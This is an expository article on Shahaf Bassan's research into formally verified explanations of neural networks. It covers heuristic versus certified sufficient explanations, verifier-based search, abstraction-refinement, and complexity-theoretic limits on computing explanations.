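# Shahaf Bassan on what interpretability can and cannot formally guarantee

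## Who Shahaf Bassan is and what the position says

Shahaf Bassan is a computer scientist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem who studies explanations of machine learning models, particularly which ones can be proved correct. A neural network uses a very large set of learned numbers to turn an input, such as an image or a patient's record, into a prediction, but nobody can read the reasons for the prediction directly from those numbers. Researchers in explainable AI (XAI) have built many tools to supply the reasons, but Bassan holds that most come with no proof that their output is right. Some kinds of explanation can be proved correct, while for others computing a proof is impractical.

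Bassan began a doctorate in January 2023 under Guy Katz, whose group develops software for proving properties of neural networks. The CV that Bassan posted in February 2026 lists fifteen papers on explaining models, published from 2023 on. All fifteen have co-authors, including Katz on thirteen, so credit for the results is shared. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues, November 2026) extends the work to a new family of networks and still gives the Hebrew University as Bassan's affiliation. Since 2025 Bassan has also helped to organise the monthly online TIAI (Theory of Interpretable AI) seminar.

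The evidence for Bassan's individual views is a homepage and some material from talks. On the homepage, as of March 2026, Bassan wrote that some of the strongest interpretability methods rely on "hand-waving" arguments, which makes them "difficult to fully trust". Bassan was blunter in *Formal XAI*, the slides for a June 2025 talk: "If we can't trust the explainer, we can't trust the model." In the talk's abstract, included in the announcement *Formal XAI* (2025) by IARCS, an Indian computing research association, Bassan called many existing methods "heuristic, which makes them unreliable". A workshop programme from ELLIS (2025), a European network of AI researchers, lists a Bassan keynote in Copenhagen that December titled "Explanation, Guaranteed! Provable Certificates for Machine Learning Explanations".

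These statements differ in strength. A method without a guarantee may still be right nearly every time, so calling it unreliable requires evidence of how often it goes wrong. The line about trusting the explainer also goes too far if taken literally, because people can have other reasons to trust a model, such as a long test record. But anyone who trusts a model because of an explanation is exposed to any errors in that explanation.

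### Heuristic explanations

The best-known tools perform feature attribution, scoring each input feature (a pixel, a word, a blood pressure reading) for its influence on a prediction. LIME fits a simple linear model to the network's behaviour close to one input and takes the scores from that model. SHAP uses a formula from game theory, in which a feature's score is a weighted average of how much the output changes when the feature is added to each possible set of the other features. Anchors finds a small set of features that, when held fixed, nearly always keeps the prediction the same. It does this by sampling variations of the input, and it gives no scores.

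Each of these is a heuristic explanation in practice, but for different reasons. Anchors relies on sampling. If a thousand sampled variations all keep the label, that is good evidence that exceptions are rare under that way of sampling, but it can't rule out an exception that nobody sampled. SHAP averages over more than 500 million sets for each score when a model has 30 features, so for neural networks people estimate the scores. Boetius, Bassan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Verified SHAP* that, as a result, correct values to check the estimates against are available only for toy-sized networks or simpler models. Their algorithm computes proved lower and upper bounds on the exact score, and can tighten them to any desired precision given enough time.

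Even exact attribution scores can be unreliable. In an abstract for the TIAI seminar, Blair Bilodeau described a theorem on a class of attribution methods that includes SHAP: for moderately rich models, these methods can fail to beat random guessing when someone uses them to infer how the model behaves. The theorem supports Bassan's distrust, but Bilodeau's conclusion favors better testing, which doesn't require proofs. Once a user has defined the task concretely, Bilodeau argued, running the model many times can work better than many complex attribution methods.

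### Verifiers and sufficient explanations

Bassan's alternative depends on a neural network verifier, a program that proves a stated property of a network for every input in a region or else finds a counterexample. A user gives the verifier a network, a condition on the input and an unwanted condition on the output. The verifier searches for an input that meets both conditions, and returns SAT if one exists and UNSAT if none does.

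The usual application is adversarial robustness: the user asks whether any small change to a picture of a panda could make the network label it as something else. An explanation needs only a small change to that question. Hold some features at their actual values, let the rest vary, and ask whether the prediction can change. If it can't, the features being held are a sufficient explanation. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, define a set of features $S$ as sufficient for the prediction on input $x$ when

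$$\forall x' \text{ with } \|x'-x\|_p \le \varepsilon:\quad \arg\max_j f(x_S;\,x'_{\bar S})_j \;=\; \arg\max_j f(x)_j .$$

Here $f$ is the network, which outputs one score per class, and $\arg\max$ picks the class with the highest score. The input $(x_S; x'_{\bar S})$ takes the features in $S$ from the original $x$ and all other features from $x'$. The radius $\varepsilon$ limits the distance between $x'$ and $x$, and $p$ sets how that distance is measured. In older versions of the definition, the other features may take any value. The version with a radius is easier to check, but its guarantee holds only within the radius. If the network is fully robust within the radius, no feature needs to be held fixed, so even the empty set is a sufficient explanation.

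The same authors work through an example small enough to check by hand. A network with three input features receives $(0, 1, 1)$ and gives class 1 a score of 15 and class 2 a score of 46, so it predicts class 2. To check whether the second and third features are sufficient for this prediction, the verifier holds both at 1 and lets the first take any value from 0 to 1. One neuron in the middle layer multiplies the three features by 2, 2 and 1 and adds the results, so its value is between 3 and 5. Carrying such ranges through to the output puts the score for class 1 between 15 and 22 and the score for class 2 between 46 and 55. Even the lowest score for class 2 is above the highest for class 1, so a few lines of arithmetic show that the two features are sufficient across infinitely many inputs. Ranges computed this way can be wider than the true ones, so if they had overlapped, the result would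 have been inconclusive and the verifier would have needed a finer method.

Sufficiency alone is trivial to achieve, because the set of all features is always sufficient. Researchers in this area therefore look for small explanations, on the common assumption that shorter ones are more informative. A sufficient explanation can be small in two senses. It is subset-minimal if no proper subset of it is sufficient, and cardinally minimal if no sufficient explanation has fewer features.

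*Towards Formal XAI* (Bassan and Katz, 2022), the first paper in this line of work, shows the difference on another toy network. The network has three features that can each be 0 or 1, and all three are 1 in the example. Features 1 and 2 together are sufficient, and neither is sufficient alone, so the pair is subset-minimal. But feature 3 is sufficient by itself, so it is the cardinally minimal explanation, at half the size.

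The standard way to find a subset-minimal explanation is to start with every feature held and try to free them one at a time. If the verifier proves that the prediction stays the same when a feature is freed, the feature stays free. Otherwise it goes back into the explanation. Testing single features is enough because sufficiency is monotone, meaning that adding features to a sufficient set never makes it insufficient. Refaeli and colleagues note that the result can depend on the order. In the toy network, a search that tries to free feature 3 first ends with the pair, while one that tries it last ends with feature 3 alone.

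On real images, the results look less like a highlighted object than one might expect. *VeriX* (2024), a parallel project at Stanford University, includes a verified explanation for a handwritten "2" that contains white pixels along the stroke and some pixels from the black background. Without the white pixels at the bottom, the digit might pass for a 7, and some dark pixels on the left and in the middle must stay dark to rule out a 0 or a 3.

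All of this depends on the verifier answering in reasonable time, and in the worst case it may not. Katz and co-authors proved in 2017 that verification is NP-complete for networks built from ReLU units, the common kind of neuron that passes positive values on unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a "yes" is quick to confirm given the right evidence. Verification is in NP because anyone given a counterexample can run the network on it and check. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in the class, because a fast method for one of them would yield a fast method for all. Nobody has found a fast method, meaning one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A subset-minimal explanation takes one verification query per feature, so a 28-by-28-pixel digit image takes 784.

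### Earlier work on formal explanations

The definition of sufficiency and the basic search both predate Bassan's work. Joao Marques-Silva, a founder of formal explainable AI (research on explanations that are defined mathematically and proven to meet the definition), dates the area to "circa 2018" in the slides of his summer school lecture, *An Overview of Symbolic Explainability* (2024). In *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations*, Weinbauer, Stadler and colleagues (2026) trace the idea through a 2018 paper by Shih and co-authors and a 2020 paper by Adnan Darwiche and Auguste Hirth. Shih's group borrowed the term "prime implicant" from logic, where it means a set of conditions that guarantees a conclusion and contains nothing superfluous. Darwiche and Hirth wrote of "sufficient reasons", and others say "abductive explanation" for the same thing. Alexey Ignatiev, working with Marques-Silva,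 supplied the framework of freeing one feature at a time, which Bassan and Katz say their search follows.

The idea is easiest to see in a model that people can read. Marques-Silva's slides from ANITI (2023), an AI institute in Toulouse, contain a small decision tree that predicts whether someone will read a post. The person skips long posts, reads short ones that start a new thread, and reads short follow-ups only if the author is known. For a short follow-up by a known author, the tree's branches give three conditions for predicting that the person will read it. The condition that the post is a follow-up is unnecessary, because the person also reads short posts by known authors that start new threads. The length and the author are sufficient. So even a model that seems to explain itself can produce explanations with unnecessary conditions, and identifying them requires a definition of what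 is unnecessary.

Like other groups, such as the one behind *VeriX*, Bassan and co-authors apply this programme to neural networks. They use verifiers to do the checking, look for ways to make it faster, and study which explanations are feasible to compute.

### Three claims, and the views opposed to them

It helps to split the position into three claims, because each needs a different kind of evidence.

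Almost by definition, heuristic methods give no guarantee, at least if they sample or approximate. How much this matters in practice is an open question that only experiments comparing heuristic explanations with certified ones can answer.

Working examples show that software can certify some guarantees for the networks on which it has been run. How far this extends depends on the verifiers. According to Bassan's slides of June 2025, verifiers could handle networks of fewer than 100 neurons in 2017 and about ten million by the time of the slides, but still could not be applied to state-of-the-art models. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) takes the same approach to circuits, the parts inside a network that are supposed to produce a given behaviour.

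The remaining claim, that some guarantees are computationally out of reach, rests on theorems. In *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024) complain that many known results about interpretability "remain informal", and propose formalizing them with complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem requires. They want to sort explanations by whether they can be computed efficiently, given the type of model and whether the explanation concerns one prediction or the whole model. Cardinally minimal explanations for general neural networks can't be computed efficiently in the worst case, but this leaves open how hard they are to find for a particular network. Exact SHAP scores are also very hard to compute in the worst case, yet Boetius and colleagues computed them on larger problems than earlier exact methods could handle.

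Critics can argue that heuristics which do well in tests are good enough. They can also argue that sufficiency is the wrong property to prove, because on nine of the ten text, protein and molecule datasets that Weinbauer and colleagues examined, no classifier that fits the labels can have a sufficient explanation for every input. Inputs of fixed size, however, such as images of one resolution, always have a sufficient explanation. Others doubt that proofs will ever scale to the largest models, including the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which in 2024 called provable guarantees for large neural networks "unworkable as a long-term goal".

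## What a proof adds to an explanation, and what it costs

### How often heuristic explanations fail

In *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, Bassan and colleagues checked whether explanations from two heuristic tools, Anchors and SIS ("sufficient input subsets"), were sufficient. Both tools look for a small set of features that is enough for the prediction, but neither offers a proof. The researchers used 100 images each from the standard datasets MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small photographs of things like cats and airplanes) and GTSRB (German traffic signs). The table gives the share of explanations that were sufficient and the average time per image.

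| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 25%, 0.56 s | 3%, 1.2 s | 17%, 0.14 s |
| SIS | 22%, 323 s | 0%, 554 s | 6%, 95 s |
| Certified, on the full network | 100%, 208 s | 100%, 1,838 s | 100%, 23,504 s |
| Certified, with abstraction | 100%, 122 s | 100%, 1,181 s | 100%, 10,235 s |

The certified methods score 100% because they return only sets that pass verification, but they can take much longer. Even the faster one took almost three hours to explain one traffic sign, while Anchors took a seventh of a second. Giving up the proof doesn't always save time, though, since SIS was slower than the faster certified method on MNIST.

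Anchors has a good defence, which is that it aims at something else. It looks for a set $S$ that keeps the prediction with high probability when the other features vary at random:

$$\Pr_{z \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\,\text{class}(z) = \text{class}(x) \;\middle|\; z_S = x_S\,\right] \ge 1-\delta .$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution the samples come from, and $\delta$ is the rate of exceptions the user will tolerate. A verifier tests the worst case, so it rejects a set over a single exception, even if the set works 99.9% of the time. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (Bassan, Eliav and Gur, 2025) distinguishes these two standards as probabilistic and robust sufficiency, and recommends the robust kind for safety-critical systems, where one exception may matter a great deal.

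They also report a far better worst-case result for Anchors. On MNIST, 97.5% of its explanations held up at a radius of 0.12, twelve times the radius in the first experiment. But the two experiments used different networks and different tests. In this one, Bassan, Eliav and Gur ran an adversarial attack, an automated search for a change that flips the prediction, and counted an explanation as sufficient if the attack failed. An attack can miss such a change, so the 97.5% may be too high. The first experiment used a verifier, CORA, which computes ranges that are sure to contain the network's outputs. If those ranges are too wide, CORA can't prove that a sufficient set is sufficient, so the 25% may be too low. Neither figure measures how often Anchors misleads people in ordinary use.

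A fairer comparison gives the heuristic the same goal as the certified method. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, using networks that predict credit risk from tabular data. They ran one search algorithm twice, first with a verifier and then with 1,000 evenly spaced samples in place of each verifier query. Sampling took 5 to 7 seconds per explanation, compared with 133 to 318 for the verifier, but a later check confirmed only 31% of the sampled explanations on one dataset and 25% on the other. The sampled explanations were also smaller on average, because the search had dropped features that it should have kept. This is probably a hard case for sampling, because a search for the smallest possible set stops where one more change would flip the prediction, so a small error is enough to spoil the result.

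Feature attribution has a different problem, which is that its scores can do no better than guessing at some tasks. Bilodeau's theorem establishes this for both SHAP and integrated gradients, which adds up the network's sensitivity to each feature along a path from a reference input to the actual one. Computing the scores more accurately doesn't help, so the theorem applies even to the certified SHAP values of Boetius and colleagues. A sufficient explanation avoids the problem because it is defined as a statement about how the network behaves. A proof shows that this statement is true, but it may not be what someone wanted to know.

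### Freeing one feature at a time

The standard algorithm starts with every feature held and tries to free them one by one. It is greedy, meaning it never revisits a decision, but monotonicity guarantees that the result is still subset-minimal. Suppose the algorithm kept feature $i$ when the set of held features was $S_i$. It did so because the verifier found $S_i \setminus \{i\}$ insufficient. After that the algorithm only removed features, so the final set $S$ lies inside $S_i$, and $S \setminus \{i\}$ lies inside $S_i \setminus \{i\}$. Holding fewer features can't make an insufficient set sufficient, so $S \setminus \{i\}$ is insufficient too. This is true for every feature $i$ in $S$, and every proper subset of $S$ lacks at least one of these features, so no proper subset is sufficient.

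This argument does not show that $S$ is the smallest sufficient set overall. Freeing one feature early may force two others to stay in $S$, as in Bassan and Katz's toy network.

The order therefore strongly affects the size of an explanation. On MNIST, Bassan and colleagues got explanations averaging 153 pixels when they tried the pixels with the least effect on the output first, 176 when they ordered pixels by SHAP-style scores, and 231 when they went through the image in plain order. Bassan and Katz used LIME to choose the order. So the certified methods still rely on heuristics, but only for this choice. A bad order makes an explanation larger, but the verifier ensures that it is still sufficient.

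### Proving sufficiency on a smaller network

Each query is slow on a large network, so *Explaining, Fast and Slow* runs most queries on a smaller one. The method, abstraction-refinement, comes from software and hardware verification. The program merges neurons that behave alike to form a smaller, "abstract" network, tries to prove sufficiency there, and restores some detail if the proof fails.

For example, the toy network with input $(0, 1, 1)$ has three neurons in its middle layer. With features 2 and 3 held at 1 and feature 1 free, the neurons' values lie in the ranges 3 to 5, 3 to 5, and 6 to 7. They feed into the score for class 1 with weights 2, 1 and 1, so that score lies between $3\cdot2+3\cdot1+6\cdot1=15$ and $5\cdot2+5\cdot1+7\cdot1=22$. Replacing the three neurons with a single one leaves less to compute but widens the range of the score. The single neuron's range has to cover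 all three, so it runs from 3 to 7, and its weight is $2+1+1=4$, which puts the score for class 1 between 12 and 28.

| Network | Features held | Class 1 | Class 2 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 and 3 | 15 to 22 | 46 to 55 | sufficient |
| Merged into one neuron | 2 and 3 | 12 to 28 | 31 to 59 | sufficient |
| Merged into one neuron | 3 only | 4 to 28 | 17 to 59 | inconclusive |
| Refined to two neurons | 3 only | 8 to 22 | 37 to 55 | sufficient |

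On the merged network, the ranges for the two classes stay apart when features 2 and 3 are both held, which proves that the pair is sufficient. With only feature 3 held they overlap, so the proof fails. Splitting the merged neuron in two narrows the ranges enough to separate them again, and feature 3 turns out to be sufficient by itself. (Adding up the weights like this is a simplification that isn't safe in general. The real method deletes the merged neurons and adds the whole range of their possible contribution to the next layer.)

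Sufficiency carries over from the small network to the original because of how the ranges nest. Write $f$ for the original network, $f'$ for the merged one and $f''$ for the refined one. The last two output ranges instead of single numbers, and for every input $x'$ in the region

$$f(x') \in f''(x') \subset f'(x').$$

If class 2 scores highest throughout the widest ranges, it also scores highest in any narrower ranges inside them and for the true output. But an explanation that is minimal for the merged network may not be minimal for the original network. If class 2 is no longer guaranteed in the merged network once a feature is dropped from the explanation, the feature may matter to the original network, or the ranges may be too wide.

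When an input seems to break the explanation, the program runs it through the original network. If the prediction changes there too, the feature has to stay in the explanation. If it doesn't, the program refines the reduced network and tries again. The reduced network starts with 10% of the neurons and grows by 10 percentage points each time, up to the full network if necessary. The final explanation is the same one that the greedy algorithm would find on the full network. Every intermediate set of features is also sufficient, so a user can stop early.

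The method saves time because smaller networks are faster to query. On the traffic-sign network, a query took 1.9 seconds on average with 10% of the neurons and 15.7 seconds with 90%. Overall, the method cut computing time by 41% on MNIST, 36% on CIFAR-10 and 56% on GTSRB. These savings are useful, but they don't change what is feasible as a hundredfold speed-up would. On a small medical text benchmark, whose network has few nonlinear neurons to merge, the time fell only from 0.71 to 0.66 seconds.

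### Other ways to cut the cost

In 2022, Bassan and Katz had tackled a different problem, how to tell whether a subset-minimal explanation is close in size to the smallest one. Their program looks for pixels that can each flip the prediction on their own. Every sufficient explanation has to include all of these. It then looks for pairs of pixels that can flip the prediction together, since every sufficient explanation must include at least one pixel from each pair. Counting these requirements gives a lower bound on the size of the smallest explanation, and the explanation found so far gives an upper bound. For MNIST networks with only 40 neurons in their two hidden layers, the upper bound after an hour was on average 1.61 times the lower bound.

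*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) frees features in batches rather than one at a time. Two features can each be harmless alone but flip the prediction together, so testing features separately doesn't show that a batch is safe to free. FAME instead computes a limit on how far each feature could push the output towards another class, and adds up the limits. If the total is smaller than the winning class's guaranteed lead, it can free the whole batch at once. On one traffic-sign network this took 7.4 seconds per explanation, compared with 185 seconds for VeriX+, the successor to *VeriX*. The comparison slightly favours FAME, because its sets at that stage are sufficient but not proven minimal. Proving minimality as well brought the time to 138 seconds.

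*Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* changes the network instead. A neural additive model passes each feature through a small network of its own and adds up the results:

$$f(x) = \beta_0 + \sum_i f_i(x_i).$$

Because the features can't interact, the verifier can work out separately how much each one could weaken the prediction. The program sorts the features by this amount and holds fixed the ones that could weaken it most. A binary search finds how many it needs to hold, which takes about five queries on the full model for 30 features. The result is the smallest sufficient explanation, which is usually too hard to compute for ordinary networks. On a breast cancer dataset, Bassan and colleagues got explanations of 4.0 features on average, while the greedy algorithm gave more than 16. The method isn't always faster than the greedy algorithm, which finished first on one of the credit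 datasets because the sorting took so long. It also doesn't help anyone who already has an ordinary network.

### Giving up the proof

Bassan has also worked on explanations without proofs. The self-explaining network of Bassan, Eliav and Gur learns to produce an explanation along with each prediction. The June 2025 slides present it as a way to scale further by relaxing sufficiency.

During training, the network processes every input twice. On the first pass it outputs a prediction and a set of features. The program then alters all the features outside that set and runs the network again. Training penalises the network for wrong predictions, for changing its prediction on the second pass, and for choosing a large set. How the program alters the other features depends on which kind of sufficiency is required. It can set them to a fixed value, sample them at random, or use an adversarial attack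 to search for values that change the prediction.

The method works on ImageNet, a collection of photographs far too large for the certified methods above to handle. An explanation takes about a ten-thousandth of a second and covers 0.46% of the image on average. But 19% of the explanations failed when Bassan and colleagues attacked them, and the true failure rate may be higher because attacks can miss failures. The network's accuracy also fell by 4.7%. Under the same attack test, 11% of Anchors' explanations failed, but they covered a fifth of the image and took two minutes each.

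These explanations are heuristic by the standard in Bassan's talks, because training for sufficiency makes it more likely but doesn't guarantee it. Relying on such training fits poorly with the slogan about not trusting a model whose explainer we can't trust, but it seems a reasonable choice for large networks, where certified explanations aren't available.

### Is sufficiency the right thing to prove?

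A certified explanation is proven correct only within its radius. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* used a radius of 0.01 for digits and traffic signs, where pixel values normally run from 0 to 1. For CIFAR-10 it used 0.001, because the network was "not very robust". A person would hardly see changes this small, and the proof does not cover larger ones, such as a pixel going from black to white.

Small radii also produce the odd result that when a network is fully robust, the empty set is already a sufficient explanation. Boumazouza and colleagues dealt with this by averaging their results only over images where the network wasn't robust. They also write that a smaller explanation is "strictly better" as long as it is sufficient, which would make the empty set the best explanation possible. Someone who asked why the network saw a 7 would learn from the empty set that no small change will alter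 the prediction, but nothing about what makes the image a 7.

One could choose a larger radius, but then the explanations grow. In one MNIST test, the average explanation was 59 pixels at a radius of 0.007 and 219 at 0.012. In the main experiment, it was 204 of the 784 pixels when time ran out, about a quarter of the image. That is a lot of pixels for a person to make sense of, and the number depends heavily on the radius, which the user has to pick.

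Some of those pixels may not even matter. The greedy algorithm keeps a feature when the verifier finds a change that flips the prediction, but in practice it also keeps the feature when the verifier runs out of time. In *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2026) tested a digit-recognition network with about 230,000 ReLU units, which is large for this field. On the three images they tested, the standard method produced sufficient explanations that averaged 452 pixels. The verifier had not found a flipping change for any of those pixels, so the method kept them all only because the verifier ran out of time.

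Their remedy is to report the undecided features separately. The new method sorts pixels into those that can provably vary without changing the prediction, those with a known change that flips it, and those the verifier couldn't settle. The method still lets unsettled pixels vary in later queries, which makes flipping changes easier to find. On the same images, it found 207 pixels with a known flipping change and left 249 undecided, in 74 minutes instead of four hours. In one MNIST test image, the standard explanation covers much of the picture, while the pixels with a known flipping change cover only a small part and suggest how the digit could turn into another.

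Another objection is that holding some features fixed and changing the rest can produce images unlike any in the network's training data, and the network's behaviour on those images may be irrelevant. Bassan, Eliav and Gur raise this against methods that explain a network after training, and note that the resulting explanations often fail to match human intuition. The same objection applies to a verifier, which has to account for every combination of values in the region, however unnatural. A small radius limits how strange the images can get, but it also narrows the guarantee. Self-explaining networks are trained on such partly altered images, which should make their behaviour on them more sensible.

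Some evidence suggests that certified explanations identify the relevant features. In images of traffic signs, 93% of the pixels in Bassan and colleagues' certified explanations fell on the sign, compared with 60% for Anchors. Overlap with the sign is an imperfect test, though, because if a network had wrongly learned to rely on the background, its explanation should consist mostly of background pixels. Bassan and Katz tried to make explanations easier to read by grouping neighbouring pixels into "bundles" and holding or freeing each bundle as a whole. They found the results more comprehensible, but they based this on their own inspection of examples, not on a test with users.

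### How far verifiers reach

Every certified result here depends on the verifier. Bassan's 2025 slides listed verifiers as handling up to ten million neurons, which is still smaller than state-of-the-art models. Bassan and colleagues acknowledge in the paper on additive models that verifiers still fall short of such models in 2026. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) ranked 13 tools that July and write in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that verifying neural networks "remains an open problem".

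Verifiers are software and can be wrong. The competition's rules award 10 points for a correct answer and deduct 150 for an incorrect one. Rounding is a particular problem because many verifiers treat a network as if it computed with exact real numbers, while the network people run rounds at every step. Near the boundary between two classes, the exact and rounded versions can produce different classifications. Ladner and colleagues describe their new rules for checking counterexamples as a compromise that doesn't fully solve this.

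Each explanation takes many verifier queries, so explanations are practical only for networks much smaller than the largest a verifier can handle. On the CIFAR-10 version of the network with 230,000 ReLU units, De Palma and colleagues needed about seven hours per image for a standard explanation and nearly two hours for their own kind, with each query limited to one minute.

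## What complexity theory says cannot be computed

Better verifiers and faster hardware may reduce these running times. Complexity theory can show where that progress is likely to stop, because its results cover every possible algorithm for a task, including ones not yet discovered.

In 2020, Barceló and co-authors proposed using complexity theory to measure interpretability. They call a class of models, such as decision trees or neural networks, interpretable for a given kind of explanation if a computer can find that explanation efficiently for any model in the class. Efficiently means in polynomial time, so the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. In this narrow sense, a linear model with ten thousand weights can count as interpretable, even though nobody could make sense of all the weights. Bassan and colleagues built on the proposal in *Local vs.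 Global Interpretability*.

### Problems harder than NP

A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a short proof that can be checked quickly, and in coNP if every "no" answer does. Deciding whether a given set of features is sufficient for a network's prediction is in coNP, because a single input that keeps those features but changes the prediction proves that the answer is no. A "yes" means that no such input exists, and nobody knows a kind of short proof for this that works for every network.

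Finding the smallest sufficient set is harder still. As a yes-or-no problem, it asks whether some set $S$ of at most $k$ features is sufficient:

$$\exists S,\ |S|\le k,\quad \forall z:\quad f(x_S;\,z_{\bar S}) = f(x).$$

Even checking that a given set is sufficient is a coNP problem. Problems of this form, where one choice has to work against every possible response, make up the class $\Sigma_2^P$. Looking for a chess move after which no reply gives checkmate has the same form. $\Sigma_2^P$ is at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, where each new level adds another "for some" or "for all". Most researchers believe that the levels all differ, but nobody has proved it.

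The table gives Bassan and colleagues' results for three kinds of model, along with the earlier results they build on. A local set is sufficient for one prediction, and a global set is sufficient for every input. "Complete" means the problem is among the hardest in its class. The features are yes-or-no values, and those outside the set can take any values.

| Model | Check a local set | Check a global set | Find the smallest local set | Find the smallest global set |
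|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision diagrams | polynomial | polynomial | NP-complete | polynomial |
| Linear models | polynomial | coNP-complete | polynomial | coNP-complete |
| Neural networks | coNP-complete | coNP-complete | $\Sigma_2^P$-complete | coNP-complete |

The decision diagrams here generalise decision trees. Checking one set is easy for these diagrams, but finding the smallest local one is hard because there are so many possible sets.

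Linear models show the opposite pattern. A linear model adds up the weights of the features that are present and predicts "yes" if the total passes a threshold. A program can easily explain one prediction by holding fixed the features whose change could move the total furthest toward the opposite prediction. Telling whether a feature ever matters is much harder, because the feature can change the result only if some combination of the other weights lands close enough to the threshold. Looking for such a combination is a version of Subset Sum, the NP-complete problem of deciding whether some numbers on a list add up to a given target.

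### Why the smallest global set is easier to find

The smallest set that explains a whole network is easier to find than the smallest set that explains a single prediction, because a network has only one minimal global set.

The proof is short. Suppose that $S_1$ and $S_2$ are both globally sufficient, and take any two inputs $x$ and $z$ that agree on the features the two sets share. Let $w$ be an input that agrees with $x$ on $S_1$ and with $z$ on $S_2$. Then

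$$\begin{aligned}
f(x) &= f(w) && \text{because } S_1 \text{ is sufficient,}\\
f(w) &= f(z) && \text{because } S_2 \text{ is sufficient,}\\
f(x) &= f(z) && \text{so } S_1\cap S_2 \text{ is sufficient too.}
\end{aligned}$$

If $S_1$ and $S_2$ were two different minimal sets, their overlap would be a smaller sufficient set inside at least one of them, which contradicts minimality.

The number of minimal sets for a single prediction can reach the order of $2^n/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ features. Suppose a model with 30 features predicts "yes" when at least 15 are on, and an input has all 30 on. Any 15 features are sufficient and no 14 are, so this prediction has about 155 million minimal explanations. They are all the same size here, but in general their sizes can differ, and a program has to find the smallest.

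Because there is only one minimal global set, the greedy search finds it regardless of the order in which it tries the features, using one verifier query per feature. Uniqueness also explains why the problem drops from $\Sigma_2^P$ to coNP. One can refute the claim that some set of $k$ features is globally sufficient by naming $k+1$ features and giving, for each, two inputs that differ only in that feature and get different predictions.

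The minimal global set therefore consists of every feature that can change the prediction by itself. This set is useful for checking that a model ignores a protected attribute such as gender, but it may be worth little as an explanation. The global problem is easier partly because its solution is less informative. In the 30-feature example, the set contains all 30 features, and Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) acknowledge in *Unifying Formal Explanations* that the strict global definition often yields nearly all the features, which makes it "less informative".

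Global questions about neural networks are not always easier to answer than local ones. A feature is locally necessary if every sufficient set for the prediction contains it. If the features are binary, a program can test this by flipping the feature and running the network once. The global question, whether a feature is necessary for every input, is coNP-complete.

### Averaging over a dataset

Bassan, Huang and Katz loosen the global definition in two ways. They allow some exceptions, and they can take the inputs from a fixed dataset $D$ instead of considering every possible one. A set $S$ is then globally sufficient at level $\delta$ if

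$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\left[\Pr_{z\sim D}\big(f(z)=f(x)\,\big|\,z_S=x_S\big)\right]\ge\delta .$$

Let $x$ be a random row from the dataset and $z$ a random row among those that match $x$ on the features in $S$. The model has to put $x$ and $z$ in the same class with probability at least $\delta$. The local version keeps $x$ fixed at the input someone wants to explain.

Averaging over $x$ restores monotonicity, which the local version lacks. Suppose a model has two yes-or-no features and predicts "yes" unless feature 1 is on and feature 2 is off. All four inputs are equally likely, and the input to explain has both features on. With no features held fixed, the prediction stays the same in three of four cases, a local score of 75%. Holding feature 1 fixed lowers the score to 50%, because the prediction stays the same in only one of the two remaining cases. A greedy search can therefore stop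 too early. Averaged over all four inputs, the same step raises the score from 62.5% to 75%.

Holding another feature fixed can never lower the average score. Within a group of matching rows, the score is the chance that two random rows have the same class, which equals the sum of the squared class shares. The extra feature splits the group into smaller ones, and because squaring is convex, the average of their sums is at least as high as the original group's sum.

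As a result, a greedy search finds a subset-minimal global set in polynomial time for any model that is quick to run, including neural networks. Finding a subset-minimal local set is still NP-hard for neural networks and tree ensembles, even with a fixed dataset.

The smallest global set is harder to find, but Bassan, Huang and Katz show how to approximate it if the features are statistically independent. For contrastive reasons, the sets of features that can change a prediction, their method stays within a factor on the order of $\ln|D|$ of the smallest size, where $|D|$ is the number of rows in the dataset. They call this factor a constant because the dataset is fixed, but for 10,000 rows the logarithm is about 9. For sufficient sets, the bound has an extra term that depends on how much the features interact. For local explanations, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a set within any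 fixed factor of the smallest size, even when the dataset has just one row, unless P (the class of problems solvable in polynomial time) equals NP.

These gains come with a much weaker guarantee, which covers only the dataset. An input outside the dataset could match on all the features in the set and still get a different prediction. Features that the model doesn't use can also score well under this definition. If a patient's ID number is an input feature, for example, fixing it leaves only one matching row, so the ID alone scores 100%.

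Restricting explanations to real data answers the objection that verifiers test unnatural inputs, but in-distribution explanations need not be unique. If a dataset records height in both centimetres and inches, an explanation can use either column. The uniqueness proof fails because the mixed input $w$, with one height in centimetres and a different height in inches, never occurs in the data.

### Ensembles, additive models and SHAP

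An ensemble combines the predictions of several models, for example by majority vote. In *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025) show that checking sufficiency is easy for one linear model but coNP-complete for an ensemble of just two. A program can handle a few decision trees by going through every combination of one leaf per tree, which takes about $m^k$ steps for $k$ trees with $m$ leaves each. Three trees with 100 leaves each have a million combinations, but 100 such trees have $10^{200}$. The problem stays hard even if each tree is tiny, as long as the number of trees can grow, so the researchers recommend a few deep trees over many shallow ones when explanations matter.

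The $\Sigma_2^P$ result for networks doesn't apply to additive models because their features don't interact. This is why Bassan and co-authors could find the smallest local set for additive models with so few queries. Exact SHAP scores are also efficient to compute for these models.

Computing exact SHAP scores is #P-hard for general networks. #P consists of counting problems, such as counting the inputs that lead to a given prediction, and researchers believe it is harder than NP. In the ensembles paper, Bassan and colleagues show that computing them is also #P-hard for tree ensembles, but takes polynomial time for any fixed number of trees if the features are independent.

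### What the theorems imply for actual networks

All these results concern the worst case in a class of models. To prove them, researchers construct models that encode a known hard problem, and training may never produce such a model.

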